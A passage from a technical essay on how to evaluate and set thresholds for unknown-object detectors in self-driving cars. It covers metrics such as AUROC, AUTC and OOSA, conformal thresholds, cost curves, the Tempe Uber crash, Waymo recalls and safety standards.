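| SNGP, scenes | 99.1% | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| SNGP, house numbers | 99.1% | 5.0% | 0.8% |

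Both methods are now old, so these figures don't show what current systems can do. But they do show that you can't predict how many unknowns a detector will miss from its false-alarm rate. An engineer who had tested ODIN only on the unfamiliar photographs would have expected it to miss about one in 23 unknowns, but at the same threshold it missed half of the house numbers.

The surrogates gave a much stricter threshold because they looked more like the known classes than the test unknowns did. ODIN then missed fewer unknowns, but its false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 19.6%. No single threshold suited both collections of unknowns. This one was close to the best balance available for the house numbers, where the two error rates would have been equal at 18.5%, but it was far too strict for the unfamiliar photographs, where ODIN could have kept both errors below 5%.

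### Rewarding a wide gap

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also propose a metric that accounts for the spacing of the scores. Two systems can both have an AUROC of 100% even if one leaves a wide gap between the highest unknown score and the lowest known score and the other leaves almost none. Engineers would prefer the system with the wide gap because they could put the threshold almost anywhere in it.

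The area under the threshold curve (AUTC) needs scores between 0 and 1. As the threshold rises from 0 to 1, the false-alarm rate goes up and the unknown acceptance rate goes down. AUTC averages the areas under these two curves:

AUTC = (area under the false-alarm rate + area under the unknown acceptance rate) / 2

Lower AUTC values are better. AUTC is 0 if every known object scores 1 and every unknown object scores 0, and it averages 0.5 if the scores carry no information.

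The formula simplifies. A known object with a score of 0.80 is a false alarm at every threshold above 0.80, so it adds 0.20 to the first area before averaging. An unknown object with a score of 0.60 gets through at every threshold up to 0.60, so it adds 0.60 to the second. Therefore:

AUTC = (1 − average known score + average unknown score) / 2

For the twelve road objects, the averages are 0.766 and 0.543, which gives an AUTC of 0.388.

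AUTC depends on averages, so rescaling the scores changes it. Squaring all twelve scores lowers it to 0.369. A steeper rescaling, which pushes scores above 0.65 towards 1 and those below it towards 0, could bring it close to 0.25. Neither rescaling changes the order of the objects, so the system can reach the same operating points as before. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They add that AUTC weights both kinds of error equally and can penalise scores that are accurate probabilities.

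Their own results give mixed support for the metric. On the unfamiliar photographs, SNGP had a better AUTC than ODIN (26.4% against 33.6%), but it missed more than three times as many unknowns at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Changing the threshold also affected SNGP more, lowering its unknown acceptance rate by 11 percentage points, compared with four for ODIN. Within each method, however, the collection with the highest AUTC showed the largest change. AUTC may therefore help identify which unknowns make a given system sensitive to its threshold, but it seems unreliable for comparing systems whose scores use different scales.

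### Should a metric depend on a threshold?

*OpenAUC* argues that an open-set metric should be insensitive to the threshold, because nobody knows during training how common unknown objects will be. Cruz and colleagues agree with the paper that the metric should be a single number and should check both the classification of known objects and the rejection of unknown ones, but they disagree about the threshold. They argue that an engineer who reads a table of AUROCs still has no threshold to deploy. They want a metric to indicate a threshold that is optimal under stated circumstances and also works on new data with new unknown classes.

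*OpenAUC*'s argument is reasonable for researchers who compare training methods with no particular use in mind. For a finished system, though, choosing the threshold is one of the steps that can go wrong, and a metric that doesn't depend on the chosen threshold can't show whether it was a bad choice.

Cruz and colleagues start from open-set accuracy (OSA), which is a weighted average of two rates at a threshold θ:

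OSA(θ) = α × CCR(θ) + (1 − α) × unknown rejection rate(θ)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. By default, it equals the share of known objects in the data, which makes OSA the share of all objects that the system handles correctly. At a threshold of 0.50, the road detector accepts and correctly classifies five known objects and rejects two unknown ones, so OSA is 7/12, or 58%. At 0.70, it still accepts and correctly classifies the same five known objects but rejects three unknown ones, so OSA rises to 8/12, or 67%, its highest value at any threshold.

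But finding that 0.70 is best requires the test objects. For Operational Open-Set Accuracy (OOSA), engineers choose the threshold without them. They gather a validation set of known objects and surrogate unknowns, and find the threshold with the highest OSA on that set. They then keep that threshold and calculate OSA on a test set with different known objects and different unknown classes. If the validation set had led them to choose 0.50, the road detector's OOSA would be 58%. The difference between that and the best possible 67% is the accuracy lost by choosing the threshold in advance. Both values are worth reporting, because a low OOSA can come from a poor threshold or from scores that would give low accuracy at any threshold.

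### When easy surrogates set the threshold

Cruz and colleagues used OOSA to test their own scoring method, PostMax, which divides an image's largest logit by the length of its feature vector. PostMax then converts the result into a probability, using a distribution fitted to correctly classified training images. The division helps because, in the large ImageNet networks they examined, unknown images tended to have longer feature vectors than known ones. Studies of small networks had found the opposite.

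The unknown classes came from a larger version of ImageNet and were divided into an easy set and a hard set, which resembles the known classes more closely. In one experiment, the threshold was chosen using part of the hard set and tested on the easy set. In another, it was chosen using the easy set and tested on the hard set. The table compares PostMax with the largest softmax value on two large networks.

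| Network | Surrogates | Test unknowns | AUROC, PostMax | AUROC, softmax | OOSA, PostMax | OOSA, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiera-H | Hard | Easy | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.818 | 0.740 |
| Hiera-H | Easy | Hard | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.634 | 0.673 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | Hard | Easy | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.813 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | Easy | Hard | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.647 | 0.672 |

PostMax has the higher AUROC in every row, but on both networks the softmax value has the higher OOSA on hard unknowns when the threshold is tuned on easy ones. The reversal is specific to the hard set, since PostMax still came first on the other six collections of unknowns with the same easy surrogates.

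The two-normal model with equal spreads suggests how a better ranking can lead to a worse result. If both errors have equal weight and wrong labels are ignored, the best threshold lies halfway between the average known score and the average surrogate score. On Hiera-H, PostMax separates the easy surrogates better than the softmax value does (AUROC 0.86 against 0.79), so its halfway point lies further below the known scores and its threshold is more lenient. The model gives a false-alarm rate of 22% for PostMax and 28% for the softmax value. At these thresholds, it predicts that PostMax rejects 61% of the hard unknowns and the softmax value 62%, so the only benefit of PostMax's better ranking is that it keeps more known objects.

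Cruz and colleagues say that the hard set is closer to telling similar classes apart than to a typical open-set problem. In driving, however, look-alikes such as the shopping cart are a main concern. Hard surrogates seem safer for tuning the threshold, but they cause more false alarms, as ODIN's results showed.

### Who sets the weight?

The weight α may also have contributed to the reversal. The second experiment used 50,000 known images and 50,000 easy unknowns for tuning, which gives a default weight of 0.5. The test used 10,000 known images and about 49,000 hard unknowns, which gives a default weight of 0.17. If both stages used the default, the threshold was tuned for a different balance of errors than the test scored. A score that depends mostly on rejecting unknowns favours the method with the stricter threshold.

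In the two-normal model, it is possible to calculate how far α moves the best threshold. OSA stops improving where one more false alarm costs as much as one more accepted unknown. For scores with a standard deviation of 1 and averages that are d apart, that point is:

best threshold = midpoint − ln(α / (1 − α)) / d

The table applies this to a system with an AUROC of 0.95, for which d is 2.326, again ignoring wrong labels.

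| Weight α | False-alarm rate | Unknown acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 32% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 12% |
| 0.999 | 0.002% | 96% |

The last row is the default weight for a road with one unknown per 1,000 objects, where the best threshold hardly rejects anything.

Cruz and colleagues assume that engineers usually know roughly how many unknown objects to expect, and that most applications don't need very low unknown acceptance rates. Neither assumption fits driving well. Cruz and colleagues let engineers choose α for their application, which seems necessary for driving. With the default weight, OOSA figures, like AUPRC figures, are hard to compare between test sets of different composition.

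### Surrogates that the network has already seen

A threshold can be even further off if the network was trained on unknown objects. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) compares networks trained on part of ImageNet with and without extra images of unknown classes. The table shows the results when the unknown classes resemble the known ones and the score is the largest softmax value. Outlier Exposure is nearly the same as the Entropic Open-Set loss.

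| Training method | AUROC | AUOSCR | OOSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes only | 80.1% | 64.9% | 76.4% |
| Extra class for unknowns | 84.5% | 68.5% | 65.2% |
| Outlier Exposure | 84.5% | 66.9% | 71.6% |
| Objectosphere | 85.1% | 67.8% | 71.2% |

Training on known classes alone ranks last on both area metrics and first on OOSA. This ranking would make sense if the validation unknowns came from the same classes as the training unknowns. A network trained on those unknowns learns to give their classes very low scores, so even a lenient threshold rejects them. Unknown objects from new classes score higher, and many get through.

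When van den Bergh and colleagues used the extra-class network's largest logit as the score instead of its largest softmax value, its OOSA rose from 65.2% to 79.7%, slightly above the 78.8% for the network trained only on known classes. AUROC rose much less, from 84.5% to 89.2%, so much of the drop in OOSA with softmax probably came from the threshold. An engineer who trains with surrogate unknowns should hold some of those classes out of training and use them to set the threshold, because unknown objects on the road will also be new to the network.

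Bahavan and colleagues leave OOSA out of their evaluation of *SmoothOperator* because it needs a surrogate set, which often comes from another dataset. They argue that a threshold chosen on such a set has little to do with the actual boundary between the known and unknown classes under study. For a metric with a threshold, they prefer the CCR at an unknown acceptance rate of 5%.

This is a good reason not to rank training methods by OOSA alone, since a different surrogate set could change the order. But the CCR at 5% gets its threshold from the unknown test objects, which is possible only in a benchmark. Bahavan and colleagues also needed surrogates, and used images from other datasets as unknowns to tune the strength of their method. An engineer who wants to limit the unknown acceptance rate has to rely on surrogates too. Calculating OOSA with several surrogate sets, some easy and some hard,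 would at least show how much the result depends on the choice of set.

### Thresholds from known data alone

Engineers can avoid surrogates by limiting the false-alarm rate instead. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning scores into decisions with a guaranteed error rate, makes this exact even for a small sample. It works as follows:

1. Collect n known objects that played no part in training, and compute their scores.
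2. Choose a limit ε for the false-alarm rate, and let k be ε × (n + 1), rounded down.
3. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest of the n scores.

The proof needs only one assumption, that the next known object comes from the same source as the n collected ones, so that any order of the n + 1 scores is equally likely. If there are no ties, the new object is then equally likely to have the lowest score, the second lowest and so on. The system rejects it only if it is among the k lowest, which has a probability of k / (n + 1). This is at most ε. (Ties can only make a false alarm less likely, because the system accepts an object whose score equals the threshold.)

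With 999 known objects and a false-alarm limit of 5%, k is 50, so the threshold is the 50th lowest score. The guarantee doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution or on how good the detector is. A strict limit needs many objects, though. If the limit is 0.1% and n is below 999, k is zero, and the only threshold guaranteed to meet the limit is one that accepts everything.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the samples engineers could have collected. With one sample of 999, the rate will usually lie between about 3.7% and 6.4%. The 5% is also an average over known objects, so the rate could be 2% for cars and 20% for pedestrians. To protect every class, engineers can compute a threshold for each class and use the lowest, but the system will then accept more unknown objects. The n scores should come from different objects, not from repeated frames of the same one.

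The guarantee covers only known objects. The calculation doesn't use unknown objects, so the detector could accept anywhere from 0% to 100% of them. With the eight known road objects and k = 1, the threshold is the lowest known score, 0.40, and the false-alarm rate is guaranteed to be at most 1/9, or 11%. At that threshold, the detector still accepts three of the four unknown objects. ODIN's results show the same problem on a larger scale.

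Engineers can use the same method to limit how often unknowns are accepted by applying it to surrogates. They rank the surrogate scores from highest to lowest and set the threshold just above the k-th score. The guarantee holds for new unknowns that come from the same source as the surrogates. Suppose the limit is 1%, but only half of the unknown objects on the road come from that source. The guarantee doesn't cover the other half, so the overall acceptance rate could be as high as 50.5%.

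Engineers may want both guarantees. The limit on false alarms sets a maximum threshold, and the limit on accepted surrogates sets a minimum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no threshold meets both limits, and the engineers need a better detector or looser limits.

### When known objects change

Even the guarantee for known objects fails if they start to look different after deployment. A new camera, a dirty lens or low winter sun can lower the scores of ordinary cars and pedestrians, so that the scores no longer follow the distribution used to set the threshold.

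Suppose that a system in the two-normal model has an AUROC of 0.95, that engineers set its threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate, and that all scores shift by the same amount after deployment.

| Change in all scores, in standard deviations | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Unknown acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.95 | 26% | 5% |
| −0.5 | 0.95 | 13% | 12% |
| None | 0.95 | 5% | 25% |
| +0.5 | 0.95 | 1.6% | 43% |

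AUROC stays the same because the order of the scores does not change. But the operating point shifts substantially, and a developer who repeated only the AUROC test on the new data would not detect the shift.

Research on radio fingerprinting treats this problem unusually strictly. Radio fingerprinting identifies a transmitter by small imperfections in its hardware, so that a network can recognise registered devices and reject rogue ones. Receivers have imperfections too, so a registered device can look different on another receiver. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-Anchored Joint Adaptation* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold using only registered devices recorded on the first receiver, then tests the system on a second one. It uses no unknown devices from the second receiver to train, tune or choose a model.

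They describe two ways for the threshold to fail. First, changing the receiver lowers the scores of registered devices, which leads to false alarms. Second, training the network to make signals from both receivers look alike, the obvious remedy, can also pull unknown devices towards the registered ones and raise the unknown devices' scores. Their method uses a few milliseconds of labelled signal from each registered device on the new receiver. It trains the network to keep each device's recordings from the two receivers close together and to make its scores less sensitive to the receiver.

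Yao and colleagues report the benchmark and deployed results separately. On a set of Wi-Fi recordings, the system accepted 4.69% of unknown signals at a threshold that keeps 90% of the registered ones on the second receiver. Finding that threshold requires the test data. At a threshold set in advance on the first receiver, the system accepted 0.75%. A stricter threshold always accepts fewer unknowns, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the system works better in deployment. Judging the 0.75% also requires knowing the share of registered devices that the system rejects at the same threshold.

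Car makers could copy the approach by recording a few labelled drives with each new camera and resetting the threshold on them. Between these drives, they can track the share of all objects the system rejects, which requires no labels. If unknown objects are rare, this share nearly equals the false-alarm rate. In the model, with one unknown per 1,000 objects, the share rises from about 5% to 13% when all scores fall by half a standard deviation.

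An increase in the share of rejected objects could also mean that the car has reached a road with many unknown objects, so lowering the threshold automatically would be risky. A decrease is easier to overlook. If all scores rise by half a standard deviation, the share of rejected objects drops from 5% to 1.7%. Passengers would notice fewer needless stops, but the system would mistake 43% of unknown objects for known ones, up from 25%.

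## How should errors be weighed when safety is at stake?

Choosing a threshold requires judging how bad it is to accept an unknown object compared with rejecting a known one. If engineers can put a number on the harm from each type of error, they can calculate which point on the ROC curve gives the least expected harm.

### The cheapest threshold

Let C_U be the cost of accepting an unknown object as known, and C_K the cost of rejecting a known one. With prevalence π, unknown rejection rate R and false-alarm rate F:

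expected cost per object = π(1 − R)C_U + (1 − π)F C_K

Lowering the threshold slightly moves the system right and up along the ROC curve. A step to the right costs πC_U per unit, and a step up saves (1 − π)C_K per unit. Lowering the threshold pays as long as the curve is steep enough for the savings to exceed the costs. The cheapest point is therefore where the curve's slope has fallen to:

slope = [π / (1 − π)] × [C_U / C_K]

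Suppose one object in 1,000 is unknown and accepting it is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The best threshold is then where the ROC curve, with known objects as the positive class, has a slope of 100/999, or about 0.1. If known and unknown scores are normally distributed with equal spreads and the AUROC is 0.95, this threshold is 2.15 standard deviations below the average known score. At this threshold, the system rejects 57% of unknown objects and 1.6% of known ones.

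Applied to a single object, the rule is to reject it if its probability of being unknown is above C_K / (C_U + C_K), which is 1/101 here. Because this cutoff is so low, the threshold that minimizes total weighted error gives 28 false alarms for every unknown object it catches.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | False-alarm rate | Unknown objects rejected | False alarms per unknown object rejected |
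|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08% | 21% | 4 |
| 100 | 1.6% | 57% | 28 |
| 1,000 | 12% | 88% | 140 |
| 10,000 | 43% | 98% | 440 |

The cost ratio matters a great deal, but nobody knows it precisely. If the true ratio is 100 but engineers set the threshold for 1,000, the expected cost is equivalent to 0.135 false alarms per object, which is higher than the 0.1 from never rejecting anything. If the true ratio is 1,000 but they set the threshold for 100, the cost is 0.45, compared with 0.24 at the correct threshold.

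The slope depends on prevalence and the relative harm of a miss only through their product. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, a motorway where one object in 10,000 is unknown has the same best threshold as the first row of the table, which lets 79% of unknown objects through. But collisions are also worse at motorway speed. If that makes a miss ten times as harmful, the best threshold again lets 57% through.

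AUROC does not determine the cost either. In the main example, the three model systems with an AUROC of 0.95 have a minimum cost per object of 0.083 if the known scores are twice as spread out as the unknown scores, 0.059 if the spreads are equal, and 0.034 if the unknown scores are twice as spread out as the known scores.

### Does AUROC contain hidden costs?

Every threshold minimizes the expected loss for some weighting of the two kinds of error. An average over thresholds is therefore also an average over weightings, and Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, worked out which weightings AUROC implies. He assumed that engineers always use the threshold that minimizes the expected loss for the weighting that applies. The average loss is then a linear function of AUROC, provided that the thresholds are distributed like the scores of all the test objects.

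But those scores come from the system under test, so AUROC weights the cost ratios differently for each system. In the equal-spread model, with equal numbers of known and unknown objects, ratios above 10 get 29% of the weight for a system with an AUROC of 0.95, but only 5% for one with an AUROC of 0.80. How bad it is to hit a ladder doesn't depend on which detector the car uses, so Hand calls AUROC incoherent as a measure of cost. He compares it to measuring two people with rulers whose units depend on each person's height.

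Hand's alternative, the H measure, applies the same distribution of costs to every system. The original default treats equal costs as most likely and gives cost ratios of 100 or more only about 0.03% of the weight, so it is a poor fit for driving. A later default assigns higher costs to errors on the rarer class. He recommends that researchers who have a view about the costs use their own distribution and report the default alongside it.

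Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the incoherence comes from assuming perfect thresholds. The best threshold on validation data may not be the best one in use. They instead set the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen test object, whatever the costs, and treat every balance between the two errors as equally likely. With the combined weight of the two errors scaled to 1, this gives:

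expected loss = (1 − AUROC) / 2 + 1/4

These assumptions are the same for every system, so the objection no longer applies. However, they describe an odd user, one who picks the threshold at random. Because a random threshold is often a bad one, even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 0.25, and an AUROC of 0.95 only raises this to 0.275.

The reply seems mathematically correct but of little help to a car maker, because an engineer who knows that missing an obstacle is far worse than slowing down needlessly won't pick a threshold at random. Both sides accept that AUROC is a consistent measure of ranking, but it is a mistake to read it as a measure of how much harm a system would cause.

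### Plotting the cost

Engineers who are unsure about the costs can plot them instead of averaging them. Drummond and Holte's cost curve, which Flach and colleagues favour when thresholds are well chosen, combines prevalence and cost in one number between 0 and 1:

z = πC_U / [πC_U + (1 − π)C_K]

scaled cost = z(1 − R) + (1 − z)F

Each threshold becomes a straight line from its false-alarm rate at z = 0 to its unknown acceptance rate at z = 1. The best threshold for any z is the one whose line is lowest at that value.

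In the main example, z is 0.09. At that value, applying the 0.50 threshold to the twelve road objects gives a scaled cost of 0.159, which is worse than the 0.091 from rejecting nothing. Rejecting only the cardboard box is the best option, with a scaled cost of 0.068. Twelve objects are far too few to choose a real threshold, but the calculation is the same for a large test.

With a cost ratio of 100, z is 0.01 on a motorway where one object in 10,000 is unknown, and 0.67 near a building site where one in 50 is. A developer can mark that range on the plot and check whether the same system has the lowest expected loss throughout. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) give similar general advice to choose thresholds using whatever is known about the conditions of use, and then compare the expected losses.

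Cruz and colleagues' open-set accuracy can also weight errors by severity. Setting its weight α to 1 − z = 0.91, instead of the default 0.999, makes a missed unknown object count 100 times as much as a false alarm.

The cost formula still lacks separate terms for known objects given the wrong label and unknown objects that the detector ignores. In the earlier detection example, system B ignored 40 fewer unknown objects than system A but labelled 25 more as known classes, at the same false-alarm rate. B therefore has the lower cost if the cost of ignoring an unknown object is more than 62.5% of the cost of labelling it as a known class.

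### From frames to encounters

So far, each object has counted as one decision, but a detector decides again in every frame. At ten frames a second, with twenty objects in each frame, it makes 720,000 decisions an hour. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces 720 false alarms an hour, or one every five seconds. The 1.6% rate, which looked best when each object counted once, produces about three a second.

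A tracker, which links the boxes around one object from frame to frame, can merge these alarms. How much this helps depends on why the alarms occur. Suppose each object stays in view for five seconds, so the 720,000 decisions concern 14,400 objects.

If false alarms come from particular objects, such as an oddly shaped lorry that scores low in every frame, 0.1% of objects trigger them, which makes 14 merged alarms an hour. If the errors are instead independent from frame to frame, about 5% of objects trigger at least one, and merging still leaves 700 alarms an hour. Requiring three consecutive rejections would cut the independent errors to about one alarm in 1,400 hours, but it would not prevent alarms from objects that score low in every frame.

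Waiting for three rejections also takes time. In the equal-spread model, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the system rejects only 22% of unknown objects per frame. If frames are independent, three rejections in a row would take nearly 12 seconds on average, longer than the object is in view. At the looser threshold, where the system rejects 57%, three in a row would take about one second, with only about three false alarms an hour.

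Real errors lie between these extremes. If they all came from particular objects, the looser threshold would cause about 230 alarms an hour even after merging. Engineers therefore need to choose the threshold with the tracker running on recorded drives.

### Time to react

The distance at which a detector first flags an obstacle matters as much as the number of errors it makes. If a car brakes at 7 m/s², starting half a second after it flags an obstacle, it needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 69 metres from 100 km/h. A car that first flags a ladder at 40 metres can therefore stop in time at 50 km/h but not at 100 km/h.

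Per-frame error rates don't account for how far away an object is when the detector gets it wrong. Suppose two ladders are each in view for 50 frames. The detector mistakes the first for a motorcycle only in the ten frames where it is farthest away, and the second only in the ten frames where it is nearest. The unknown acceptance rate is 20% for both, but the errors on the first ladder may be harmless, while those on the second may cause a crash.

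A more useful test scores each encounter with an unknown object in the car's path by whether the system flagged the object while the car could still stop or steer around it, and whether the flag then persisted. For false alarms, it counts needless braking or swerving per hour. An unknown object on the pavement may need no response, so it shouldn't count the same as one in the lane.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the planner responds. If slowing down gently when there is no need does a hundredth as much harm as a miss, it is worthwhile at a 1% chance that the object is unknown. If braking hard when there is no need does half as much harm as a miss, because a following car may collide with this one, it is worthwhile only above 33%. A planner with several possible responses therefore needs a threshold for each.

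### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the car's automated system had detected. The system could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
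|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

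The system detected the woman early and kept tracking her. But each time it changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it never identified that she was walking across the road. It assumed that anything classified as "other" was stationary, and treated it as an obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path.

Pedestrians were a known class, so labelling this one "other" was a false alarm in the sense used for AUROC, while "vehicle" and "bicycle" were wrong labels. A detector with a higher unknown rejection rate would not have made this car safer, because even if the pedestrian had been pushing a shopping cart that the system correctly labelled unknown, the planner would still have treated it as stationary.

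The system could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and had to build up to that gradually. By a rough calculation, it needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph, so it had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact. At that point, it still predicted that a bicycle would continue along the next lane.

The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. A high false-alarm rate can thus slow a system's response to real hazards, an effect that the simple formula does not include. When a collision was unavoidable, the system also did not brake at full strength solely to reduce its severity.

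The design relied on the human operator to intervene, but she had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its class changes, and to brake to reduce the severity of a crash.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 driverless cars because they could hit chains, gates and similar barriers. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls 1,200 Self-Driving Vehicles After Minor Collisions* (2025) reports 16 such collisions between 2022 and late 2024, none with injuries. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025), a November 2024 software release, installed across the fleet by late December, made such collisions much less likely.

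These collisions involved thin or unusual obstacles of the kind a detector may miss, but they don't prove that one did. NHTSA (2025), the US road safety regulator, describes the defect as software that may cause the cars to collide with certain barriers. Under that description, the detector could have failed to box a chain, or it could have boxed a gate correctly and the planner misjudged it. The Tempe investigators could tell such causes apart because they had the system's output at each moment.

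In a more recent case, the car's software flagged its own uncertainty. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and stop arms out. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports from the investigators' preliminary findings that the car sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past. No crash occurred, and five other vehicles also passed the bus.

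The school bus case is relevant to any system that hands uncertain decisions to a person, even though a school bus isn't an unknown object. Flagging a problem achieves nothing if that person gives the wrong answer. In November 2026, International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reported that federal regulators were investigating whether a software fix had worked, because reports of cars illegally passing stopped school buses had continued.

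### What safety standards ask

Minimising the expected cost doesn't make a system acceptably safe. In the main example, the threshold with the lowest expected cost still accepts 43% of unknown objects. A developer may have to conclude that the detector isn't good enough at any threshold.

Three standards deal with this wider judgement. One of them, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design is inadequate for the situation, as when a sensor system misreads an unusual object. It classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. Developers must reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios, and show that the remaining risk meets acceptance criteria they have justified.

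ISO/PAS 8800 extends this work to AI components in road vehicles. It calls for safety requirements for the component, suitable data and a reasoned argument that the evidence is sufficient. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. It also calls for developers to track indicators while the product is in use that would reveal false claims in the safety case.

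None of the three requires AUROC or OSCR, or sets a passing score for either. The developer has to explain how a metric supports a particular claim about risk.

An unknown hazard in ISO 21448 is also different from an unknown object. Engineers may know that ladders fall off vans, so a ladder on the road is a known hazard even if the detector has no ladder class. Conversely, a pedestrian is a known object, but a pedestrian pushing a bicycle far from a crossing may be a hazard that nobody planned for. Testing with unknown classes therefore covers only part of what the standard addresses. A useful indicator for a safety case would be how often an object's class changes once the object is within stopping distance, since this would also catch cases like Tempe.

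### What to ask for

The table lists what an assessor should request when a developer presents one of the usual headline numbers.

| Headline number | What to ask for beside it | Error it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | AUROC for each type of unknown object | Easy unknowns hide poor results on hard ones |
| AUROC | Known objects kept at the required unknown acceptance rate | The system ranks well on average but fails at the threshold the car needs |
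| AUROC on a detector's boxes | Share of all unknown objects that get no box | The score leaves out objects that the detector ignored |
| FPR95 | Which class counts as positive | A reader mistakes false alarms for missed unknowns |
| AUPRC | Prevalence in the test and on the road | A high share of unknowns in the test inflates the figure |
| AUOSCR | Closed-set accuracy and AUROC | Better classification passes for better rejection |
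| CCR at a fixed unknown acceptance rate | Both figures again, at a threshold fixed before the test | The threshold was tuned on the test's own unknowns |
| Overall CCR | CCR for each class, and a table of which classes the system confuses | Good results on cars hide poor ones on pedestrians |
| False-alarm rate | Needless braking per hour after tracking, and alarm precision | A small rate per decision means constant interruptions |
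| No missed unknowns | Number of separate objects, with a confidence interval | Repeated frames pass for independent evidence |
| Results on synthetic unknowns | Results on known objects inserted in the same way, and on matched real objects | The system responds to the editing |
| Unknown rejection rate | Share of unknown objects flagged in time to avoid them, and what the planner does next | The system flags the object too late, or the car doesn't respond properly |
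| Expected cost | Results across the plausible range of cost ratios and prevalences | The preferred system is best only under one convenient assumption |
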